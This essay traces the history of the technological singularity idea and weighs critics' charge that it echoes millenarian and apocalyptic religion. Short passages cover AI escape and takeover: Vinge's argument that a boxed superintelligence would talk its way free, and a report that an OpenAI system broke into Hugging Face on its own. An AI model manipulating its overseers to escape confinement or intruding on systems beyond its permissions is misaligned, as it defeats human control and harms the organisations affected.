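# The technological singularity as a movement of ideas, and the charge that it repeats older utopian and apocalyptic beliefs

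## What the singularity is and how a movement formed around it

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and human affairs change beyond recognition or prediction. The word goes back to a conversation between two mathematicians in the 1950s. A movement formed around the prediction in the 1990s, at first on mailing lists and later through an institute, a series of conferences and some widely read books. Since 2025 the heads of large AI companies have used the word for something they believe is close or already happening. For nearly as long as the movement has existed, critics have argued that the prediction repeats the Christian expectation of the end of the world, the Enlightenment's faith in progress, or both. People have meant at least three different things by "the singularity", and how well the criticism fits depends a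 good deal on which one it addresses.

### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI who organised much of the early movement, distinguished three meanings of "singularity" in a September essay on the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He stated a modest core claim and a strong claim for each, and most disputes are about the strong claims.

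Yudkowsky associates one meaning of "singularity", accelerating change, with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. The core claim is that change speeds up because technology helps to make more technology, while people intuitively but wrongly expect the coming decades to bring about as much change as they have already lived through. The strong claim is that the acceleration also follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

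Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, used "singularity" to mean a kind of event horizon. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and no signal from inside it can escape. Vinge's core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, that technology will soon improve on those brains, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from anything before it. The stronger claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the IBM chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves could be predicted only by someone who played as well as it did.

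The chess example does not fully support the strong claim. A spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict with great confidence that it will win. Knowing a mind's goal tells an observer something about the outcome, even if the observer cannot tell how the mind will reach it. Enthusiasts noticed this kind of problem early. In a mailing-list debate on whether people could understand posthumans (beings whose abilities far exceed those of present humans), the programmer Hal Finney (1998) discussed the popular comparison that posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects. He found it attractive but then questioned it, since people, unlike insects, have theories, including theories about many things they cannot do themselves.

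The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's mechanism to 1959 and reports Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would probably outstrip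 human powers before long and at some stage take control.

Yudkowsky's strong version requires each improvement to lead, on average, to at least one more of about the same size, a condition that Good's definition leaves open. If each improvement leads to an average of *k* more, one initial improvement yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in all. The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9, and in both cases the process dies away. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, which is why Yudkowsky compares the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction going critical. He also supposes that the steps would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and that the process would reach superintelligence (a mind far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field) before physical limits stopped it. Good's argument makes it plausible that *k* is above zero, but *k* could still be below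 1, since improvements might become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

The three core claims are compatible, but their strong versions contradict one another. Someone who extends today's curves of computing power to the year 2099 is predicting what happens after machines surpass people, which the strong event horizon rules out. They also assume that progress will continue at the same pace once machines do the research, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky spells out these two conflicts, and a third can be added. A confident account of a rapid climb to superintelligence is itself a prediction about the far side of the event horizon. Yudkowsky complained that writers who blur these views together produce "Singularity paste".

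### Where the word came from

Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the term, but it appeared in print much earlier. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation they had about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that this progress appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The only evidence of this conversation is Ulam's paraphrase, written after von Neumann's death, and he did not say which of them had used the word.

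Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term. In complex analysis, it means a point near which a function does not approach any limit, finite or infinite, and comes arbitrarily close to every value. If Ulam had that meaning in mind, he was describing a loss of predictability rather than growth to infinity. But the phrase may have been only a mathematician's figure of speech.

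Vinge revived the word in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, the earliest use in science fiction that contributors to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction have found. Later writers quote his lecture *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), given at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In it he used the word for the moment when people have to throw out their existing models of the world because "a new reality rules". Greater-than-human intelligence would bring this about, and it could be created by any of four routes: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does, an interface so intimate that its users count as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain. He expected the event between 2005 and 2030. Vinge cited Ulam's sentence but objected that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity,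 and thought that without them there would merely be a glut of technical riches.

Much of Vinge's lecture is gloomier than its reputation. He argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because each step brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He thought it hopeless to confine a superhuman intelligence. A person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly would, over some years of the prisoner's time, surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. He suspected that the physical extinction of the human race was not the worst possible outcome. Even in the kindest version, a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, until it had little fellow-feeling left for the person it had once been. Vinge also allowed that the prediction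 could fail. If nobody managed to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance would level off in the early 2000s and no superhuman intelligence would emerge.

### Extropians and Singularitarians

The first people to build a way of life around such ideas called themselves Extropians. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, some of whom were crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California. Their leading figure was Max More, a philosopher from Bristol. They used "extropy", their opposite of entropy, to mean intelligence, growth and opportunity. The glossary that More (2001) compiled for the group defines an Extropian as someone who seeks to overcome human limits, live indefinitely and become more intelligent. Transhumanism, the broader philosophy, seeks to use science and technology to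 continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form.

The singularity was one entry among dozens in that glossary. Like Vinge, More described it as a time beyond which nothing "can reliably be conceived", but he expected nanotechnology, neuroscience and AI to drive it together. An older Extropian document, which Yudkowsky quotes, had instead defined it as the moment when technological development is fastest and just about to slow down.

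In 1991 an Extropian who went by Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word had little influence for several years. Yudkowsky, who joined the Extropians' discussions as a teenager, wanted to use it for something more demanding. By his own later account, reproduced on the Alignment Forum, he decided to build a Singularitarian movement, asked Mark Plus for ownership of the word and received it. By 1996 he was already worried about appearances, and advised fellow enthusiasts to avoid the word "Extropian" where possible, because they were packaging the idea of the singularity, "not the cult phenomenon" (quoted in Twirlip of Greymist, 1996, *Re: Extropian Form Letter*). A mailing list for Singularitarians followed in spring 1999. In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, its organiser offered membership to people with "time, brains,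 influence, or money", and said that brains were in much greater supply than money.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), revised in April 2001, was the movement's founding statement. It defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who works to that end. Believing that a singularity would probably happen was no longer enough. The definition included four principles: belief in the singularity, a commitment to act, and the requirements that the event be natural and "non-mystical" and that it be for everybody. The last principle excluded anyone who wanted to become a god alone and leave the rest of humanity behind.

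Yudkowsky required that the event be non-mystical, but he expected some people to hear the prediction as religion. He wrote that anyone who identified the singularity with Armageddon or the Age of Kali was welcome to do so, but should keep quiet about it and keep the terms apart. Yet one of the principles he offered as description, not definition, is named Apotheosis, which means elevation to the rank of a god. It offers the prospect of "the true Utopia", with endless mental growth and endless life for every human being. He added at once that this future might be unattainable. Yudkowsky replied "This is not a cult" in September 2000, when a list member joked that believers should call themselves "Eliezerarians".

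### From hastening superintelligence to fearing it

In July 2000 Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original purpose was to bring about the singularity sooner. In *The Plan to Singularity*, written shortly before, Yudkowsky had set 2010 as the target date and said that 2005 would be better.

He kept most of his reasons for haste when he changed his mind. In the *Principles*, he argued that somebody will sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence. He most feared the weapons that might come from nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule. Humanity can choose only which comes first, he argued, and a superintelligence, unlike a weapon, can at least have a conscience. Delay would also leave people now living to die of old age; he put deaths at 150,000 a day and mentioned that all four of his grandparents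 were alive. Trying to suppress the technology would drive it to rogue states and terrorists. He concluded that the best chance of survival was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

The argument depends on the machine being ethical. Yudkowsky was at first sure that a superintelligent mind would also be supremely ethical, and that its ethics would look like kindness to human beings. In the 2001 text he was less confident. He still called the link between intelligence and ethics "probably true", but marked the step from ethics to kindness "unknown". He also described a class of futures in which superintelligences serve goals that give humans no special standing, "so we get broken up into spare atoms".

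Without the assumption that intelligence brings benevolence, the same premises become a reason for alarm. If superintelligence is coming, will be decisive, and has goals that depend on how its makers build it, then the worst outcome is for it to arrive early with the wrong goals. Within months of founding the institute, Yudkowsky began to turn it towards what he called Friendly AI, the problem of building a superintelligence whose goals are good for people. Over the years he became steadily less hopeful that anyone would solve that problem in time. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, by then the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This history complicates the description of the movement as a congregation awaiting paradise, because its most active founder came to spend his time trying to stop superintelligence from being built.

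### Kurzweil's public and Bostrom's caution

Kurzweil gave the idea a much larger audience. In a 2001 article, which Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* quotes, he predicted that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence within a few decades, and he called the result "a rupture in the fabric of human history". His book *The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005. In the book, the singularity became a period instead of a point, a time when technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, including death. Kurzweil dated this period to 2045 and described it as neither utopian nor dystopian. He defined a singularitarian as someone who understood the singularity and had reflected on what it meant for his or her own life. This third sense of the word, after Mark Plus's believer and Yudkowsky's activist, is the closest of the three to how people talk about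 a personal faith.

For some years the two currents shared institutions. Yudkowsky's institute ran an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012, with Kurzweil among its best-known speakers. In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, announced Singularity University, an unaccredited private school on the grounds of NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. It taught executives and graduate students to apply fast-improving technologies to large social problems, an approach that drew on the idea of accelerating change and very little on that of an event horizon. At the end of 2012 Yudkowsky's institute, which was far more worried about superintelligence, sold the Summit and the use of its name to the more optimistic Singularity University. In early 2013 the institute dropped the word "singularity" and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

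Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, explained in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) why he too avoided the word "singularity". Writers had used it in too many senses, and it had gathered "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". (A millenarian expects an imminent and total change that replaces this world with a perfected one.) He agreed that the word had a religious colouring, but thought most of its associations had no bearing on his argument, so he wrote about the intelligence explosion and superintelligence instead. Kurzweil continued to use the word, and his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* kept his earlier dates.

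### How the heads of AI laboratories use the word

The word returned in June 2025, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that humanity had passed the event horizon, that the takeoff had started, and that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". "Takeoff", as Fortune (2025) explained, is the field's term for the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and the essay's title placed Altman among those who expect it to go slowly. Some readers accused him of hype. He also borrowed loosely from Vinge, for whom the singularity was a point beyond which the future could not be predicted. Altman said humanity was already past the event horizon, yet he predicted systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing tasks in the real world in 2027.

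Altman made a stronger claim in a podcast of 25 July 2026. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said. ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* quotes him as calling it "the moment that we used to talk about at the lunch table". Elon Musk said much the same that month. Altman's claim came days after an OpenAI system had broken into another company, Hugging Face, on its own. An expert interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* denied that the breach proved the singularity had arrived. Researchers in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) also answered no, because AI could not yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter.

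That last objection applies Good's meaning of the singularity, a loop in which machines improve machines, to Altman's claim. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, relied mainly on a different meaning in a lecture to economists and bankers in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) presents the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up, and declares that it has started. Clark pointed to AI's part in solving long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems operating laboratory equipment. He also said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, and that AI was now contributing to its own development.

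This is good evidence of acceleration. It is weaker evidence of a loop that no longer needs people, and if anything it is evidence against the strong event horizon. Clark quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, but then spent the lecture telling policymakers what to expect and how to prepare. He acknowledged that he was both a narrator of events in AI and one of the agents behind them.

By December Altman had moved the date back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reported him saying that "we are on the eve of the singularity", some four months after he had announced being in it. He was now discussing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, and said he was not highly confident that it would go well for people. He wanted laboratories to agree on common limits to its speed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred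 "the foothills of the singularity". Altman could say both things without the technology having gone backwards, because the singularity may well have begun if it means accelerating change, even though Good's closed loop still lies ahead. But if the term's most prominent user can apply it in both ways, it is of little use for settling whether the singularity has occurred.

### The charge, and the three claims inside it

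The best-known form of the criticism appears in the 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, where the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Many American Protestants believe in the Rapture, a moment near the end of history when Christ will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind.

John Horgan, an American science journalist, made the joke a serious accusation. "The singularity is a religious rather than a scientific vision," he wrote in "The Consciousness Conundrum", a 2008 essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He credited MacLeod's phrase and found the yearning for transcendence behind the idea all too understandable given the state of the world. But he told scientists and engineers to work on real problems such as poverty and climate change instead of indulging in escapist and pseudoscientific fantasy. He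 later repeated the comparison in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, where he said he was as astonished by Yudkowsky's beliefs as by the geneticist Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the dead, since both men were clever. Yudkowsky had already mocked the accusation in 2007 as a "dreaded fourth meaning" of the singularity, which people arrive at when they have understood none of the other three. Kurzweil answered that his predictions rest on data about the growth of computing.

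Critics and defenders often talk past each other here because the accusation bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One form of the charge is that the singularity resembles older beliefs about the end of the world or its perfection. MacLeod asserts only this resemblance in his joke. To support it, a critic has to compare the texts and count the differences as well as the similarities. The result depends heavily on which texts the critic chooses. Yudkowsky's Apotheosis looks far more like a promise of heaven than Good's argument about machine design does. Vinge discusses extinction and minds that outgrow themselves in his lecture, but he does not promise anyone salvation.

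Descent is the historical claim that the idea came from those older beliefs, through people who read, inherited or adapted them. Resemblance alone cannot establish it, since two groups may reach similar pictures by thinking about similar questions, so a historian would want to know who read whom. Religious vocabulary is a weak clue. Good wrote that man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", and Vinge ended his lecture with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has passed beyond human comprehension. Both lines show that the writers knew the language of religion, as nearly every educated person of their time did, and the first is plainly a pun. Horgan proposes a shared psychological cause, the wish to escape, and offers no genealogy. That wish could produce the same belief twice without one group passing it to the other.

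The damaging claim is that the singularity deserves less belief than its proponents give it because it resembles or descends from older utopian and apocalyptic beliefs. Showing the resemblance or descent isn't enough to establish this. Critics also need a reason to think that beliefs of that kind or origin tend to be wrong, and that reason has to apply to the particular claim in dispute. Whether *k* is above 1 in Good's process, for example, is a question about AI research, and someone certain that every Singularitarian longed for heaven would still have to examine the research to answer it. Suspicion about motives can carry much more weight when a claim leaves little evidence to examine, as the strong event horizon claim does.

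## Millenarianism and apocalypse, and how far the singularity resembles them

Critics who take MacLeod's joke seriously call the singularity eschatological, apocalyptic or millenarian, often using the terms interchangeably in the same paragraph. The terms have different meanings, and some fit the singularity much better than others.

### Eschatology, apocalypse and the millennium

Eschatology, the broadest of these terms, is teaching about the final events of history or of the world. These events need not be near or good. A Christian who expects a last judgement at some unknown date has an eschatology. So, in a sense, does a physicist who expects the universe to run down over trillions of years until nothing can live in it.

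"Apocalypse" comes from the Greek for an unveiling. Strictly, it means a text that reports a divine revelation, as Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, though most people now use it for the end of the world by any cause. Scholars of the ancient texts usually add that a heavenly being, often an angel, must deliver the revelation to a human. Apocalypticism is the outlook of such texts, the belief that a revealed and decisive end of the present order is near, usually with a new world to follow. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an excerpt from a later book, Geraci says that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films are only eschatological, because they show the end of the old times but not the start of new ones. By that standard, a prediction that machines will simply kill everyone isn't apocalyptic either.

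"Millenarian" originally meant something narrower still, the belief that Christ would return and reign on earth for a thousand years before the last judgement. CDAMM's *Millenarianism in Ancient Judaism*, an entry in the online Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements, explains that scholars widened the word in the twentieth century. The historian Norman Cohn, who studied the revolutionary sects of medieval Europe, applied it to any religious movement that hopes for a salvation with five marks:

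- collective: the faithful enjoy it as a group
- earthly: it happens in this world and not in heaven
- imminent: it comes both soon and suddenly
- total: it brings perfection and not just improvement
- miraculous: supernatural powers bring it about or help to

Kurzweil's singularity is collective, earthly at least to begin with, due within decades and close to total. But it is not miraculous, and Yudkowsky's definition of a Singularitarian ruled out anything mystical, so Cohn's definition, read literally, excludes the movement. Later scholars loosened that definition. CDAMM reports that Catherine Wessinger's influential version allows salvation to be heavenly as well as earthly and includes secular cases, such as UFO groups that expect extraterrestrials to intervene. This seems reasonable, since some of these groups behave much as religious ones do. But it drops the one criterion that the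 singularity clearly fails to meet, so a critic who starts from the wider definition can't treat the singularity's fit as a finding.

### Geraci's four features

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who taught at Manhattan College, has made the most detailed case for a resemblance. He compares ancient apocalypses with the popular books of Kurzweil and of Hans Moravec, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist who wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) lists three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and purified bodies in which to live there. His 2010 book of the same name added a dualistic view of the universe as a separate feature.

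Geraci's ancient texts are 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. 1 Enoch is a collection of visions written under the name of Enoch, an ancestor of Noah. 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch are Jewish works from the decades after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE. According to Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, these writers all believed that God would soon defeat the evil powers that make good people suffer, establish a purified kingdom, and give its inhabitants glorified, angelic bodies.

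Apocalyptic texts divide everything into two sides in a war between good and evil, setting heaven against earth, angels against devils, and saints against sinners. Geraci argues that Moravec and Kurzweil also divide the universe in two, but into mind and body, and that they set machines against biology and software against hardware in the same way.

The division produces alienation, because the wrong side seems to be winning. "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail," the faithful complain in 1 Enoch. Moravec and Kurzweil complain about the limits of the brain, since people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thinking. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death.

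In both apocalyptic religion and writing on the singularity, relief comes with a new world. In Isaiah, God promises new heavens and a new earth, which Geraci reads as a metaphor, but in 1 Enoch and Revelation the old heaven literally passes away. Moravec expects intelligent machines to spread through space in a "Mind Fire" that leaves less physical action and more thought behind it, and Kurzweil writes of the universe waking up.

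People then need bodies fit to live there. Paul told the Corinthians that the dead would rise imperishable. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to upload their minds, copying the pattern of a brain into a machine, and live on as software. They also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail that the copy is as good as the original.

Geraci also finds parallels in the plot. In Revelation, Christ reigns for a thousand years before God destroys the earth and creates the New Jerusalem. Moravec likewise expects robots to provide people with a life of ease on Earth, a "comfortable tribalism", before something else replaces biological life. Evolution assures Moravec and Kurzweil of the outcome, as God's plan assured ancient believers. Geraci acknowledges exceptions among the lesser authors, such as Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher who expects people to add computers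 to their brains and keep their bodies.

The resemblance is strongest in the treatment of bodies and the dead. The hope that the dead will return does not follow from faster computers, and a reader of Paul would recognise it. The divided universe is a weaker match. The ancient division is moral, with an enemy who is going to lose, while Moravec and Kurzweil have no enemy, only a slow and perishable brain. Geraci himself observes that most apocalyptic believers objected to the sinful bodies people now have, not to bodies as such, whereas Moravec would eventually do without one. Both views count as "dualism" mainly because the word is so general. The four features also leave out judgement, which fills a good part of Revelation but hardly any of Kurzweil, because they list only what the two sets of texts share.

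Geraci claims that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their ideas from Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, which goes further than saying the two are alike. The closest he comes to testing this is a comparison with Japan. In Shinto, manufactured objects can have sacred power, as natural ones can. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the Buddha-nature, and in the early days of industrial robotics, factories often had Shinto priests perform rituals for the new machines. Geraci connects these religious views with the readiness of the Japanese to welcome robots into public life without apocalyptic beliefs. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and a comparison of two countries can't show which difference mattered.

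His scheme is still in use. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies it to current claims that technology will fix a broken world, make the body live longer and free the mind from it.

### The features applied to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good

Geraci built his case on Moravec and Kurzweil, but critics who call "the singularity" apocalyptic usually have more people in mind than that.

Kurzweil fits well. In *The Singularity Is Near* he promises that people will transcend the limits of their bodies and brains and gain control over their mortality. He foresees a universe saturated with intelligence and refers to the need for a new religion. He fits least well on alienation. Members of a subject people wrote 1 Enoch, whereas Kurzweil writes as a successful inventor impatient with biology.

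Vinge fits about half as well. His "new reality" is a new world, though not necessarily a better one. Two of his four routes, intimate interfaces and improved brains, would give people something like new bodies. But he thought that a mind which lived indefinitely would outgrow the person it had been, so it is unclear whether anybody would be saved. He also shows little sign of alienation from the present world, and admitted that he would be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away. His strong claim that nobody can see past the event horizon conflicts with the basic idea of an apocalypse, in which a seer reports what comes next.

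Vinge wrote in his lecture that the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye", which resembles Paul's statement that the dead would be changed in the twinkling of an eye. Vinge may have borrowed the phrase from Paul, but English speakers often use it without thinking of the resurrection.

Good hardly fits this pattern. He doesn't set mind against body, complain about either, or describe anyone receiving a new body, and he says nothing about the world after the explosion except that machines will have left human intelligence far behind. His opening sentence does sound apocalyptic, because he says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he was saying what people needed to do, and he didn't promise a perfected world. Geraci and Robinson don't claim otherwise. They treat Ulam and Good as forerunners, mention Vinge only in a note on lesser contributors,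 and credit Moravec and Kurzweil with giving Apocalyptic AI its direction.

The singularity most resembles millenarian and apocalyptic belief in what Moravec and Kurzweil promised machine intelligence would bring, and least in the argument that machines could come to design better machines.

### Kurzweil and Hal Lindsey

Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, compared Kurzweil with modern evangelicals instead of ancient visionaries. His main example in *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) is Hal Lindsey, who wrote the bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) with Carole Carlson. Jesus had said that "this generation" would not pass away before the end. Lindsey took this to be the generation that saw the rebirth of Israel in 1948, and concluded that the prophesied events could all happen within forty years or so of then.

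In the sequence Lindsey set out, Jesus takes believers up to meet him in the air and gives them new bodies. Seven years of tribulation follow, calm at first under the Antichrist and then catastrophic. Christ returns, destroys his enemies and rules for a thousand years of peace. After a last rebellion, he takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and puts them back together as a new heaven and earth.

Kurzweil also sets out a sequence, dividing the history of the universe into six epochs, with the singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence reorganises nearby matter into the best possible computer and spreads until it saturates the universe. He also discusses the futurist John Smart's suggestion that a civilisation that has filled its region of space might create a new universe and leave this one. This suggestion reminds Cole-Turner of the Rapture.

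Cole-Turner finds that Lindsey and Kurzweil agree on three points: the changes will come within a generation, they will come in distinct stages, and people can know the stages in advance. These points are not very distinctive, since a demographer who predicts that a population will age and then shrink over the next thirty years makes the same three claims. The scale of the change is better evidence of a likeness, because both Lindsey and Kurzweil expect the physical universe to be remade, and few forecasters of other kinds do.

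Their differences are just as plain. Lindsey believes that technology only makes human wickedness more destructive and that God will rescue humanity. Kurzweil expects technology to bring about the transformation, with anything godlike appearing only at the end of the process. Lindsey gives people almost no part in events, while in Kurzweil's account they have to build the machines, although they lose the leading role afterwards. Lindsey bases his predictions on scripture and Kurzweil extrapolates from trends, and these methods can go wrong in quite different ways.

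Cole-Turner's comparisons depend on the question he is asking. He pairs Kurzweil with Lindsey on timetables, but he thinks Vinge is closer to Lindsey on the power behind the changes, because Vinge's superhuman minds may or may not be kind. Kurzweil's confidence that the growth of intelligence is good reminds him more of Rick Warren and Rob Bell, evangelical authors who avoid Lindsey's detailed predictions.

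A writer who compares the two more loosely can find almost as many parallels as they want. *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common*, an opinion piece in the religious magazine First Things, lists eight. One is that believers in the Rapture accept religion while believers in the singularity accept "the quasi religion of materialistic scientism", which assumes the likeness to religion that the comparison is meant to show. Others credit the Rapture with bringing peace and restoring Eden, but in Lindsey's sequence these come with the millennium, after seven years of tribulation.

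### Hughes's types of millennialism

The comparison has also come from inside the movement. James Hughes, a sociologist and former director of the World Transhumanist Association, wrote a chapter on millennialism for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defined millennialism as the expectation that this world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one, and borrowed three types from Christian theology that differ in the role they give to human action.

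Premillennialists, such as Lindsey, think that everything will get much worse before the millennium and that nobody can change the timing or the outcome. Amillennialists believe that the millennium has already begun through some institution, even though bad things still happen. This became the official doctrine of the Catholic Church, which discouraged attempts to date the end. Postmillennialists hold that people have to bring the millennium about by their own efforts, a belief that inspired campaigners against slavery and alcohol. Hughes also distinguishes messianic movements, which give a unique role to one leader or group, and says that any of these hopes can turn utopian or apocalyptic, depending on whether people expect history to end well or badly.

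Hughes then classifies the futurists, calling Kurzweil "uniformly utopian" even though Kurzweil acknowledges that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. Moravec warned that humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" might routinely get eaten for their materials, and Hughes sees them as a secular version of the people left behind by the Rapture. Smart openly compares his own scenario, in which a global network joins people and machines into one mind, with the Omega Point of the Jesuit palaeontologist Teilhard de Chardin. Hughes classes the Omega Point, a final union with God, as postmillennial. The apocalyptic example is Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 called for people to voluntarily give up lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves out of control.

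Joy and Kurzweil largely agreed about which technologies were coming and when. They differed over whether the result would be good, though in 2005 they jointly condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. The same forecast thus led to both utopian and apocalyptic views, which suggests that Hughes's types describe people's attitudes to a forecast more than the forecast itself.

The types are also loose enough for one movement to fit all three. Hughes places Marxists in each: classical Marxists wait for capitalism to collapse by its own laws, foreign admirers of Stalin and Mao thought paradise had already begun, and Leninists believe a revolutionary party must bring it about. Singularitarians also fall into all three types. Hughes says most of them treat technological progress as independent of human decisions, which is close to premillennial fatalism. CDAMM's *Artificial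 Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* calls the optimistic version a form of postmillennialism, since people build their own golden age. Yudkowsky's early plan to hasten the singularity through one small institute looks postmillennial and somewhat messianic, and Altman's announcement that humanity is already in the singularity would make him an amillennialist.

Hughes meant all this to help futurists check themselves for four biases: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism, and the belief that some person or project has a unique historical mission. He did not intend it as a refutation, and he allowed that each of these attitudes is sometimes correct. Great fear, for example, was entirely justified during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

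Hughes's examples also make Geraci's claim of descent harder to defend. Hughes considers the millennial impulse universal and describes Chinese rebels who followed men claiming to be the next Buddha. In Japan, the thirteenth-century monk Nichiren founded a school of Buddhism on the idea that the world had entered a degenerate age, and his followers believed Japan had a special role in converting the world. Japan therefore had its own teaching about a last age, yet Geraci finds no apocalyptic robotics there. And if people in many cultures arrive at such hopes independently, Kurzweil might have done so too. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes later described transhumanism as a modern expression of ancient and "transcultural" aspirations.

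### Lanier's charge and Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil has answered the accusation more than once, at greatest length in reply to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality. Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) attacked six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism" and said were common among his colleagues. They include the ideas that people are nothing more than patterns of information and that Darwinian evolution explains all creativity. The sixth is that computers will soon overwhelm people and everything else, perhaps in about 2020. Lanier called this an eschatology and said that it shared a "doctrine of historical predestination" with some of history's worst ideologies, including Marxism.

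His main objection, however, was about software. Hardware was improving exponentially, but programs remained brittle, breaking before they bent, and grew bloated as fast as processors sped up. Ten years earlier his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files for searching, while his new, far faster one needed all night. Before computers could design their own successors, somebody would have to write the software to start the process, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could.

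In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier added that Kurzweil might be choosing data points to fit the curves he wanted. Plotting Sputnik, the Moon landings, the space shuttle and the then-recent failed Mars missions, he argued, could "prove" that space exploration was winding down. He also pointed out that dinosaurs kept getting bigger but never became as large as the universe, and that anyone plotting the 1960s movements for social equality would have expected a moral singularity in about 1969.

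Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, answered several of these points well. He corrected the dates, saying he expected the hardware to match a brain by 2020, the software by about 2030 and the singularity in perhaps 2040 or 2050. He said that cheaper computing always helps its users, whereas greater size may or may not help an animal. Single technologies level off, as vacuum tubes had, but so far a new one had taken over each time. On software, he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. In 1985, a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000, and by 2001 a better one with 100,000 words cost $50. To create the software of intelligence, he planned to work out how the brain does it and copy the methods.

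This rebuts Lanier's claim that software was not improving. It doesn't show that software would improve enough, and a six-year doubling time leaves much of the gap Lanier complained about. But Lanier's doubt that people could ever write programs to start the process is much less plausible now that AI contributes to its own development at laboratories such as Clark's.

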